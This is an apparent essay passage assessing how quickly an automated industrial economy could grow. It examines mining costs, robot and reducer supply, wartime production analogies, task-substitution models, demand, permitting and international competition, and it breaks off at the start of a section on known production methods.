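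The second row is the weakest of the technical corrections. Binder uses the doubled cost of mining to represent both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power, but his own detailed calculation for solar with batteries gives 0.45, far below 0.70. Applying the same lags to 0.45 with the one-industry formula gives a growth rate of about 0.40 and a doubling time of 21 months. Binder likewise writes that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. The same saving rule would then lower growth to 0.20 and lengthen the doubling time to three and a half years. A forecaster who expects the economy to give up fossil fuels early should use these lower rates.

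### Pollution, land and waste heat

Critics of rapid growth often argue that the environment would stop it. The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath (2025) gives two reasons in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*. Computers turn the energy they use into heat, and he expects any gain in their efficiency to lead to enough extra computing to raise total energy use. He also argues that faster growth would push more material through the economy, when current material use already strains what the planet can absorb.

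His essay is older than Binder's series and mainly addresses the hope that AI would speed up growth by producing knowledge. Binder's calculation does not depend on new knowledge, and it already includes the electricity the computers use. But the argument about materials applies fully, because the growth Binder describes is in the amount of steel, concrete and machinery.

Binder's tables include the filters and water treatment that American plants had in 2017, but not the harm from the pollution those plants still released. If emissions per tonne stay the same, five doublings of output mean 32 times as much pollution. Poorer ores add to it, since an economy five times today's size that mined five times as much copper from ore of half today's grade would dig up ten times as much rock. Cleaner plants would need more capital. If pollution controls added 10% to the capital of every industry, the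 growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.72, so controls would slow growth much less than refusing to permit new plants would.

Land should matter little at first. Lemoine thinks good sites for solar power are so plentiful that scarcity may be a minor concern for a long time. According to Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covering all land with an advanced solar system would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 the world uses today. Supplying today's energy would take about 0.3% of the land. Five doublings of energy use would raise that to almost 10%, and solar farms would compete with farmland and forest.

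Waste heat becomes a serious problem slightly later. Using 100 times as much energy as today would release about 3.5 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat than reactors or furnaces, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. A hundredfold increase takes six to seven doublings, or about eight years at a growth rate of 0.59 and 14 years at 0.32.

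## Modelling the build-up from today's economy

Even after the corrections, the maximum growth rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy doesn't. Machinery's share of US output would have to rise 16-fold, so the present machinery industry could supply a fast-growing economy only about one-sixteenth the size of today's. Growing at 0.79 a year, that smaller economy would take about three and a half years to reach the size of the present one.

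Money alone can't remove the shortage of machine tools. If households stopped buying clothes and restaurant meals tomorrow, clothing factories and restaurants still couldn't make lathes. Investors could save some time by using the first machine tools to make more machine tools, so a forecaster needs a model of how quickly production could shift toward them.

### A formula for the first doubling

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* begins with a simple model of two sectors. The old economy has a yearly GDP of Y, which stays constant. Each year investors put a share s of it into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If K is the automated sector's capital, K increases by gK + sY a year. Starting from nothing, after t years it reaches

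K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The automated sector needs κ (kappa) units of capital for each unit of yearly output. It therefore produces as much as the old economy, and total output has doubled, when K equals κY. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

Binder uses a κ of about 3, roughly the ratio for the US economy today. He takes 13% as an upper limit for s because the United States now invests that share of GDP in structures, equipment and housing. With g at 0.6, gκ/s is 1.8 / 0.13, or about 13.8. The natural logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7, so the first doubling takes 2.7 / 0.6, or 4.5 years. The table gives the time in years for other values.

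| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

With g at 0.6, cutting investment 130-fold, from 13% to 0.1% of GDP, less than triples the time, because the automated sector soon makes most of its own capital. In the 4.5-year case, outside investment adds up to about 59% of one year's GDP, a fifth of the capital the sector ends up with. If investors put in a tenth as much, the sector would be a tenth as large at every date. To reach the same size, it would have to grow another tenfold, which takes at most 3.8 more years when g is 0.6.

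The value of κ looks too high. The US ratio includes houses, which machines don't need. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting everything must make at least 60 cents of new capital a year for each dollar of capital it has, so its κ can't be more than about 1.7. With that value, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

The 13% share is also too generous, since much of that investment replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. If investors diverted all of it, the old economy would shrink. Diverting only half would add about a year to the first doubling. A more serious flaw is that the formula lets the automated sector spend its share of GDP on anything it needs, even things the economy makes very little of.

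### Binder's model of 71 industries

To include such shortages, Binder divides the US economy into 71 industries and imagines a planner who controls all of them. At each moment, the planner decides how much of each industry's installed capacity to use and how much new capital to build for it. Output must cover the materials that industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital and everything people consume, and only the remainder can become new capital. The planner can leave a factory idle but, in the basic version, can't take it apart for reuse.

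Binder holds consumption and net exports at their present levels, so living standards stay the same. Every industry keeps its present methods, except that robots and computers replace its workers. He uses 71 industries instead of 398 because the larger problem takes too long to solve. Using fewer industries lowers the maximum growth rate slightly, from 0.79 to 0.71 at emergency utilisation.

The planner aims to end the period with the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing mix. By the turnpike theorem, another goal would give almost the same path. A planner who ultimately wants as many shoes as possible should first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoes only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey usually saves time by getting onto the motorway quickly and leaving it near the destination.

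The table shows when the utilities industry's electricity output reaches each multiple of its present level. Binder uses this output as a proxy for the size of the whole economy.

| Electricity output | Free labour, current utilisation | Central labour costs, current utilisation | Central labour costs, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
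| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At emergency utilisation, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the one year this model gives for an economy with the ideal mix. The build-up is therefore slow only in the first few years.

Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start so small that a modest diversion of resources greatly increases their output. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, partly because it is already large, so the planner has less slack to redirect towards it. Power stations also need a lot of capital for each unit of output, and the economy has to make their machinery first.

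Total output grows faster than electricity at first. In the emergency case, investment passes 60% of output by the second year. Consumption stays fixed at about four-fifths of today's output, so when its share falls to 40%, total output must be about twice today's. Measuring output in dollars at old prices would therefore give an earlier date for the first doubling than Binder's.

The 2.4-year figure also depends on plants running around the clock from the start, when the economy has hardly any robots and too few people to staff the extra shifts. The 4.3-year figure, based on current utilisation, is probably a better guide to the first few years, though it excludes construction time.

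Binder then adds construction lags and limits how much of its output the economy can save. Saving here includes replacing worn-out capital, and consumption still can't fall below today's level. The table shows how long the first and second doublings of electricity would take at emergency utilisation.

| Maximum share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
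| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then over 3.3 |

He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Saving more than about 70% of output wouldn't shorten that time, because the machinery and construction industries couldn't turn the extra savings into capital any faster. Without lags, electricity would double in under six years even if people kept consuming four-fifths of output.

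Taking apart existing capital wouldn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but letting the planner scrap some of it and reuse the components saves at most a few months in Binder's model. People still need most of what that capital provides, and much of the surplus is housing, which is little use for building factories.

The model starts with mature automation and investors ready to pay for it. In practice, investors might hesitate, and the first robot builders would be slower than later ones. But industry would probably have begun to shift towards robots and machinery before full automation arrived, which would shorten the build-up. Binder leaves out both the delays and this head start. He also assumes that electricity is generated as it is today, so a country that replaced fossil fuels during the build-up would need more capital and time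 than the model estimates.

### Whether factories could make enough robots

At emergency utilisation, Binder's model has 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. To check whether the early part is realistic, he compares it with *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI on robot factories and their suppliers. The report gives these estimates of world production.

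| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They warn against extending the humanoid trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. But growth has stayed fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and expects more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 and expects about 60,000, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*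 (2026). With either full-year total, production would have doubled about every six to seven months since 2025.

The counts may differ partly because firms disagree about what a humanoid is. AgiBot, the largest maker, counts wheeled robots as humanoids, and its rival Unitree objects to this. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

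Few of these machines work in factories. Manufacturing took 12.8% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and logistics 4.9%, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), which uses Counterpoint's data. Manufacturing's share comes to about 2,800 robots worldwide. Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid shipments to reach half a million a year by 2030, which would mean doubling about every 16 months from 2026.

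Half a million is also close to the most humanoids that present suppliers could support. The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière estimate that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the type used in joints that carry heavy loads, such as those in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Each robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the world makes 2 million of those a year, which gives the same limit.

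Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and current supplies of servo motors would be enough for 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not limit production. But more dexterous robots would need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and hands like that could triple the number of reducers per robot.

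A shortage like this doesn't appear in a model with 71 industries, because reducers belong to a much larger industry that makes many kinds of machinery. The planner can in effect turn a packaging machine into reducers. But 20 million humanoids would need 120 million planetary reducers, or 40 years of present output. Binder's robots needn't be humanoids, and simpler machines would use fewer reducers, but they would still require many new reducer plants early on.

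Reducer makers could probably expand quickly. The parts must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible if demand surged.

A surge in demand would also require new robot factories. These take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, so a shortage of human workers is unlikely to hold back the first wave of robots.

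They then consider a surge that begins at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might be 200,000 a year. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates assume that people run the expansion and leave out any help from the new robots.

Binder considers his robot numbers broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's. If production rose steadily to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled in the next year, the world would have made about 22 million humanoids in the four years after the surge began. Binder's figure of 20 million is for the United States alone, so the country would need nearly all the humanoids made worldwide, with production at the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible.

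The US might not be able to import the robots. Chinese companies shipped over 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to WAM. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that in late July the US government banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and related components. Unless the ban ends, an American build-up may have to begin by building factories that make robots and their parts.

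### Turning car factories into robot factories

Benjamin Todd gives a much higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He thinks converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If car factories could make half that total weight in robots, they would produce about 840 million a year.

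Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make, for the same reason that closure by mass can mislead. A robot contains less steel than a car but more precision joints. One reply to the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?* argues that the estimate needs a large adjustment because a robot has more motors and joints than a car. Making 840 million robots a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take about 5 billion reducers a year, nearly 1,700 times current world production.

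A reader of Todd's blog objects that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, and a shortage from one supplier can stop production. The reader compares robots with complex medical robots and chipmaking equipment, which workers still build largely by hand, and expects the scale-up to take 20 years. Twenty years seems too pessimistic, given that two companies are each shipping thousands of humanoids in six months, but the point about suppliers is sound.

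Todd asks for better information about manufacturing and says the scale-up could take much longer. Without car factories, doubling production every year from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times as fast as past ones, but there is no historical case to test this against.

### How fast wartime industries grew

Wars show how fast production can rise when buyers will pay almost anything. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after a sudden increase in demand. A multiplier of 2 means production doubled each year. The last column gives the doubling time implied by the multiplier after the increase.

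| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |
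| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for robots would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types such as arms and drones, and five to eight months for four-legged robots.

American fighter production grew faster than any economy in Binder's results, but it started with advantages that a self-reproducing network would soon lose. Car companies converted existing factories to make military vehicles and weapons, and the rest of the economy supplied power and metal. Fighter production could grow 2.8-fold a year without the electricity supply growing as fast. These cases support Binder's finding that machinery could double within months, but they provide little evidence about how fast the electricity supply could grow.

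Synthetic rubber is closer to what a build-up would require because the country had almost no industry to convert. Output grew very fast once production began, but the industry still took four years to build from near zero, even with wartime urgency and government money. The shell and drone figures show that a modern war doesn't always produce growth like that of the 1940s.

All these cases also had a buyer who wanted as much as possible immediately. Robots that work may not create that kind of demand. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a robotics company whose machines worked but were still far from ubiquitous six years later, partly because of maintenance and low profit margins.

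### Signs that a build-up has begun

Binder expects investors to start by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to restart idle factories, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Cheap goods and factories without workers would probably come only later.

These signs are easy to misread because a war or an ordinary investment boom could produce all of them. A surge in data-centre construction could raise transformer prices and electricians' wages without making industry better at reproducing itself. Machinery makers expanding their own plants would be stronger evidence of the build-up, especially if machinery and metals grew much faster than electricity. Electricity output would double only years after the build-up began, so it would be a late sign.

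Recent data from China fit this pattern. The country's metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 industrial robots in 2025, 44% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations across all Chinese industries rose by 20%. But a single year is weak evidence, and Chinese carmakers increased their installations almost as fast, by 38%.

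Idle factories weren't restarting in large numbers in 2026, judging by the low utilisation rates in the United States and China. The robot industry isn't preparing for a build-up either. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). At that growth rate, yearly installations would take about ten years to double. If they doubled every year, factories would install about 5.2 million in 2029.

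## Allowing for tasks that still need people, weak demand and legal limits

Binder's build-up model assumes that machines can do every job from the start, that owners want more factories, and that they are allowed to build them anywhere. If any of these assumptions fails, growth could start later, be slower or stop at some level. The table compares these effects for a network that would otherwise grow at 0.59 a year, the rate after accounting for construction lags and costlier mining.

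| Effect of the limit | Years to reach 10 times the starting size | Years to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Three-year delay | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Half the growth rate | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Cap at 20 times the starting size | 3.9 | Never |

The cap doesn't change how soon the network reaches ten times its size, so fast early growth isn't evidence against a cap.

### When people still do 5% of the tasks

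Suppose an economy's work consists of many equal tasks, each with the same number of workers, and machines take over 95% of them. All the workers move to the other 5%, so each of those tasks has 20 times as many people as before. If the tasks can't replace one another, output can rise at most 20-fold, however many machines there are.

In practice some replacement is usually possible. Builders could order larger factory-made sections, which take more machine work but leave less for the crew on site. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At zero, every product needs tasks in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily extra machine work makes up for scarce human work. When σ is 0.5, the formula is

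1 / output = 0.05 / h + 0.95 / m

Here h is the amount of human work on each task that needs people and m is the amount of machine work on each of the others, both relative to their starting amounts. As m grows without limit, the last term approaches zero and output approaches 20 × h. When h is 20, the limit is 400 times the starting output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same method for an economy in which people keep 10% of the tasks and finds a 100-fold rise in output.

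These limits assume that every worker can do the remaining tasks. If only a tenth of all workers can, each remaining task gets twice as many people as before. The table shows the limit on output as a multiple of starting output.

| Who can do the remaining 5% of tasks | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the workers already doing them | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| A tenth of all workers | 2 | 7.2 | 40 |
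| All workers | 20 | 72 | 400 |

With fixed proportions, growth continues at its full rate until output reaches the limit. With σ at 0.5, growth slows much earlier because each added machine raises output by less. If the network reinvests everything and nothing wears out, growth falls to 81% of its full rate when output is a tenth of the limit, and to a quarter when output is half the limit. A network that would grow at 0.59 a year with unlimited workers takes 5.1 years to grow 20-fold. A limit of 400 times the starting output barely changes that time, but a limit of 40 times raises it to 7.9 years, and growth has by then fallen to 0.15 a year.

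Binder uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that a few human tasks barely matter. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the rest. He makes a conservative assumption about substitution, but he also assumes, very optimistically, that every accountant and shop assistant could do whatever work is left. If the remaining tasks are wiring substations and repairing chipmaking equipment, the limit may be closer to 2-fold than 20-fold.

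The changing mix of industries could also lower the limit. Construction's share of output rises about fourfold on the fastest growth path. If all the tasks that needed people were in construction, each unit of output would take about four times as much human work, and the 20-fold limit would fall to about fivefold.

Binder's expectation that somebody will automate the last tasks in time depends on the same numbers. If the remaining tasks don't limit output until it reaches 20 times today's level, engineers would have eight or nine years to deal with them. The first doubling would take four to five years, and the rest of the growth about four more at 14 months per doubling. If the limit is twice today's output, engineers would have only the four or five years of the first doubling. So Binder is right if many people can learn the remaining work, but not if it needs a rare skill.

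In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about whether history supports this hope. Besiroglu, a co-author of the review above, expects investors to target whatever holds output back, because that is where the profit is. Clancy, an economist who then worked for Binder's present employer, replies that rising wages have given investors the same incentive for a century, yet growth stayed near 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that older machines each replaced a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas AI able to do any job could take over many tasks at once. This is a good reason to expect a break with the past, but it applies only to AI that can in fact do any job.

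### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how slowly growth might accelerate if automation continues one task at a time. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't raise productivity at first. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people.

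The tasks are weak links because σ is only 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take this value from a survey of studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Other recent studies put σ between 0.4 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti regard all such estimates as upper bounds, since firms also replace labour by automating more tasks. As further evidence that σ is low, they point to computers, whose share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000 even though they have become vastly more powerful and plentiful. In the table above, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the long-run limit more than fivefold.

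Fitting the model to history requires knowing the share of tasks that machines did at each date. No statistics on this exist, so the researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combined with official productivity data, the estimates imply that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

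Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic". In their own checks, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1 if automation goes only half as fast as the chatbot judged, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured independently.

To project the future, they add research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model once with the 3.6-point gap and once with the 9.5-point gap they find for the computer industry.

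| If all machines improve as they have in | Growth at the start | Later growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2% a year | 2.5% by 2075 | Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend |
| The computer industry | 4.2% a year | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, which is Jones and Tonetti's guess at how fast people get better at a fixed task. In the private-business case, however, this limit makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because so many other tasks still need people for most of that time.

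Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimates have changed between versions. In the January version, output is 19% above trend by 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to the paper, describes a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% growth by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

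Jones and Tonetti's results conflict with Binder's less than it appears from the numbers. Once machines do every task in their model, output is proportional to capital, as in Hanson's scenario, and growth explodes. Binder starts from full automation, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long the economy takes to reach it. They also fix investment at 20% of output, whereas an automated economy could reinvest far more.

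### Acemoglu's 1%

The most widely quoted low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade, or under 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

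Acemoglu's estimate is for an economy in which AI helps with some tasks and people still do most of the work. Binder objects that it essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. That premise already looks dated, because AI systems have since produced original proofs of open mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Even if an estimate of this kind were correct, it couldn't refute Binder's growth rate, because it leaves out machines that build their own workforce.

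We should expect automating a small part of the economy to raise total output only slightly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if software, about 2% of US output, became infinitely productive, total output would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5. If all work that people do at a computer, perhaps a third of output, became infinitely productive, total output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3. Both figures leave out the gain from moving the freed workers to other tasks, which the 5% example shows can be large.

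### Whether a small set of activities is enough

Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people might keep. Some, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten, don't matter to a factory network. But their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, and an expanding network would need plenty of electrical work.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Binder's employer, uses this difference in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He concedes that automating 99% of the work behind scientific and technological progress might achieve far less than automating all of it, and calls this the weakest point in his earlier argument for rapid change. He replies that fully automating a few activities might be enough. AI systems that could make better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes could multiply energy, materials and computing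 power even if most other jobs were not automated.

A narrower set of tasks also leaves more people free to do what machines can't. Suppose the industries a network needs employ a fifth of all workers, and 5% of their tasks still need people, so those tasks occupy 1% of the workforce. If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of this work, moving all workers into it could raise output 100-fold. If only a tenth of workers could do it, output could grow tenfold.

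Karnofsky admits that he hasn't shown how machines would do each activity on his short list. The list also leaves out the long supply chain behind solar panels and robots, which includes difficult physical work that machines would still have to do.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons why AI might fail to produce explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% in a year. The table gives six of them, with the review's judgement of how likely each is to prevent such growth. The last column applies to physical output.

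| Objection | Main reply | Judgement | Effect if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are enormous, and training AI keeps getting cheaper | Unlikely | Delay, or a cap if the law reserves tasks for people |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Land and energy leave room for at least a 100-fold increase | Unlikely | Cap |
| Automation takes many decades | Even a large gap between the easiest and hardest tasks should take 30 to 40 years at most | Unlikely | Lower rate |
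| Nobody can trust AI systems to work alone | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks | Unlikely | Cap |
| Research is harder than expected | Adding machine workers raises output without new ideas | Very unlikely | Lower rate |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors in US output figures show no steady bias | Unlikely | None |

They support the figure of a quarter with the same formula. If people keep 25% of tasks and σ is a third, output can rise only eightfold. Spread over 30 years, that is growth of about 7% a year, fast but far below their threshold.

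If each of the six objections had only a 15% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 62%. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that several of them depend on σ and so tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers that chance. They still put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at only about even. Clancy thinks the obstacles are decisive in combination, although none would stop growth alone. He expects raw materials to hold back some industries, missing training data to hold back others, and regulation still others. He gives explosive growth a 10–20% chance even if AI can do most or all human tasks, compared with Besiroglu's 65%.

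The review has the same independence problem as the growth estimates. Binder's employer, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the review, and Davidson and Shulman commented on drafts.

### Who would buy the output

Many plants today lack orders, and adding robots wouldn't bring in more. A growing network of automated factories would at first sell mainly to itself, with mills selling steel to machine makers and machine makers selling presses to new mills. Owners would still want to see an eventual use for the equipment before expanding further.

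The need for more goods won't run out quickly. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people who need a house can't necessarily pay for one, especially if robots have driven down their wages. Sales would then depend on how widely people owned the machines, or on how much money governments redistributed by taxing the owners.

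Clancy similarly argues that if an industry automates easily but people don't want much more of its product, the product becomes cheap and makes up little of GDP. This would also discourage investment, because a manufacturer that sells 50% more units at half the price loses a quarter of its revenue.

Weak demand would therefore lower the growth rate before it capped output. If owners reinvested only a quarter of what the network made, its doubling time would rise from 14 months to nearly five years. Output would stop growing only if nobody wanted more equipment for any purpose. Governments that feared their neighbours might keep buying weapons long after households had enough.

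### How long firms take to adopt

Binder treats slow adoption purely as a delay. He argues that a few extra years hardly matter, because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects firms to take on AI workers much as they hire skilled staff, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But generative AI is software, which a firm can start using in an afternoon. Robots need installing, and a factory owner whose machines still work may wait until they wear out.

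A delay also matters to anyone forecasting a date. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, a network that starts three years late will be about a sixth of the size it would otherwise have been on any later date.

Uneven adoption slows growth more than a uniform delay. If the makers of large transformers automated ten years after everyone else, they would hold down the growth rate of the whole network until they caught up or somebody built a competitor. Clancy adds that robots may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data they need. That should delay only the first robot in each job, since the others could copy what it learned.

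### Planning and safety law

The rules on Clancy's list of obstacles that matter most for factories are planning permission, environmental assessments, clearance for self-driving aircraft and licences for engineers and plumbers. How much a permit slows growth depends on whether equipment sits idle until it is granted. If a company can apply years ahead and order its equipment only after approval, a two-year wait delays the first plants by two years but needn't change the growth rate after that. If the equipment sits idle for those two years, the wait acts as a construction lag. Added to the ordinary lag of half a year, it cuts the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.34 and raises the doubling time from 14 months to two years.

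A fixed limit on the number of plants officials can approve each year would have a larger effect. The network would then add the same number each year, so its growth would become linear however fast the robots worked. A rule that a licensed person must supervise every plant would create a task that only people could do. If each plant needed one supervisor instead of a staff of 100, and every former employee could qualify as a supervisor, the number of plants could rise 100-fold before supervisors ran out.

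Clancy expects governments to update such rules, but slowly. Besiroglu thinks the money at stake would make them act faster, and that the owners of AI might come to shape the rules as workers lost their bargaining power. Clancy points out that Besiroglu is assuming AI is already powerful enough to change politics, which it won't be if the rules hold it back first.

### Whether competition would undo a refusal

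A society could also decide against an industrial explosion, but Binder thinks that decision would be very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, they would be used in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. When production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Even if the two countries agreed to give them up, all the others would have to join the agreement, and every country would have a growing reason to break it.

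Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself as a precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, English law restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, workers left, and the government gave up the policy. Because AI offers both wealth and military power, Erdil and Besiroglu think it will resemble nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, more than nuclear energy, which regulation held back.

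The history of restricted technologies gives some reason to doubt this. Besiroglu says regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy, human genetic manipulation and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population). Countries have restrained all three without a world government to stop rivals from going ahead. He answers that none of them promised to multiply output many times over. That is a fair distinction, but governments would have to believe the promise before seeing the results. Nuclear weapons also fit his argument poorly, since only nine countries have them eight decades after the first test.

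Automated industry would be harder to hide than a blueprint or a laboratory. An automated industrial network needs mines, smelters and power stations to grow, and these can't be moved across a border unseen as software can. Binder says such a network could be built almost anywhere, but few countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. A country with permissive laws but without those industries would depend on suppliers that might refuse to sell.

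Rivalry between states could lead to such refusals. According to Binder, the US government temporarily put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. The US has also banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots. Controls like these keep technology from rivals or protect domestic industry, so they wouldn't stop an industrial explosion. But they would make each bloc build its own supply chain, with a slower start and fewer specialised suppliers.

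A ban in one country would therefore mainly delay growth there and move it elsewhere. Trade barriers between large blocs would probably delay the build-up and temporarily slow it. Capping output would require an agreement among all countries able to make chips and machine tools, and it would have to last even though each member could see how much it might gain by leaving.

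## Estimating whether growth accelerates and where it stops

A network that only copies itself grows at a constant rate. The rate rises only if better methods let the network make its factories, and everything that supplies them, with less equipment or in less time, and it keeps rising only if those methods keep improving.

Binder holds technology fixed in his main calculation, but he expects it to change. He argues that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and the technology they built would transform production. Even before that, producers could speed up growth by switching to other methods they already know.

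### Known methods that suit cheap machine labour

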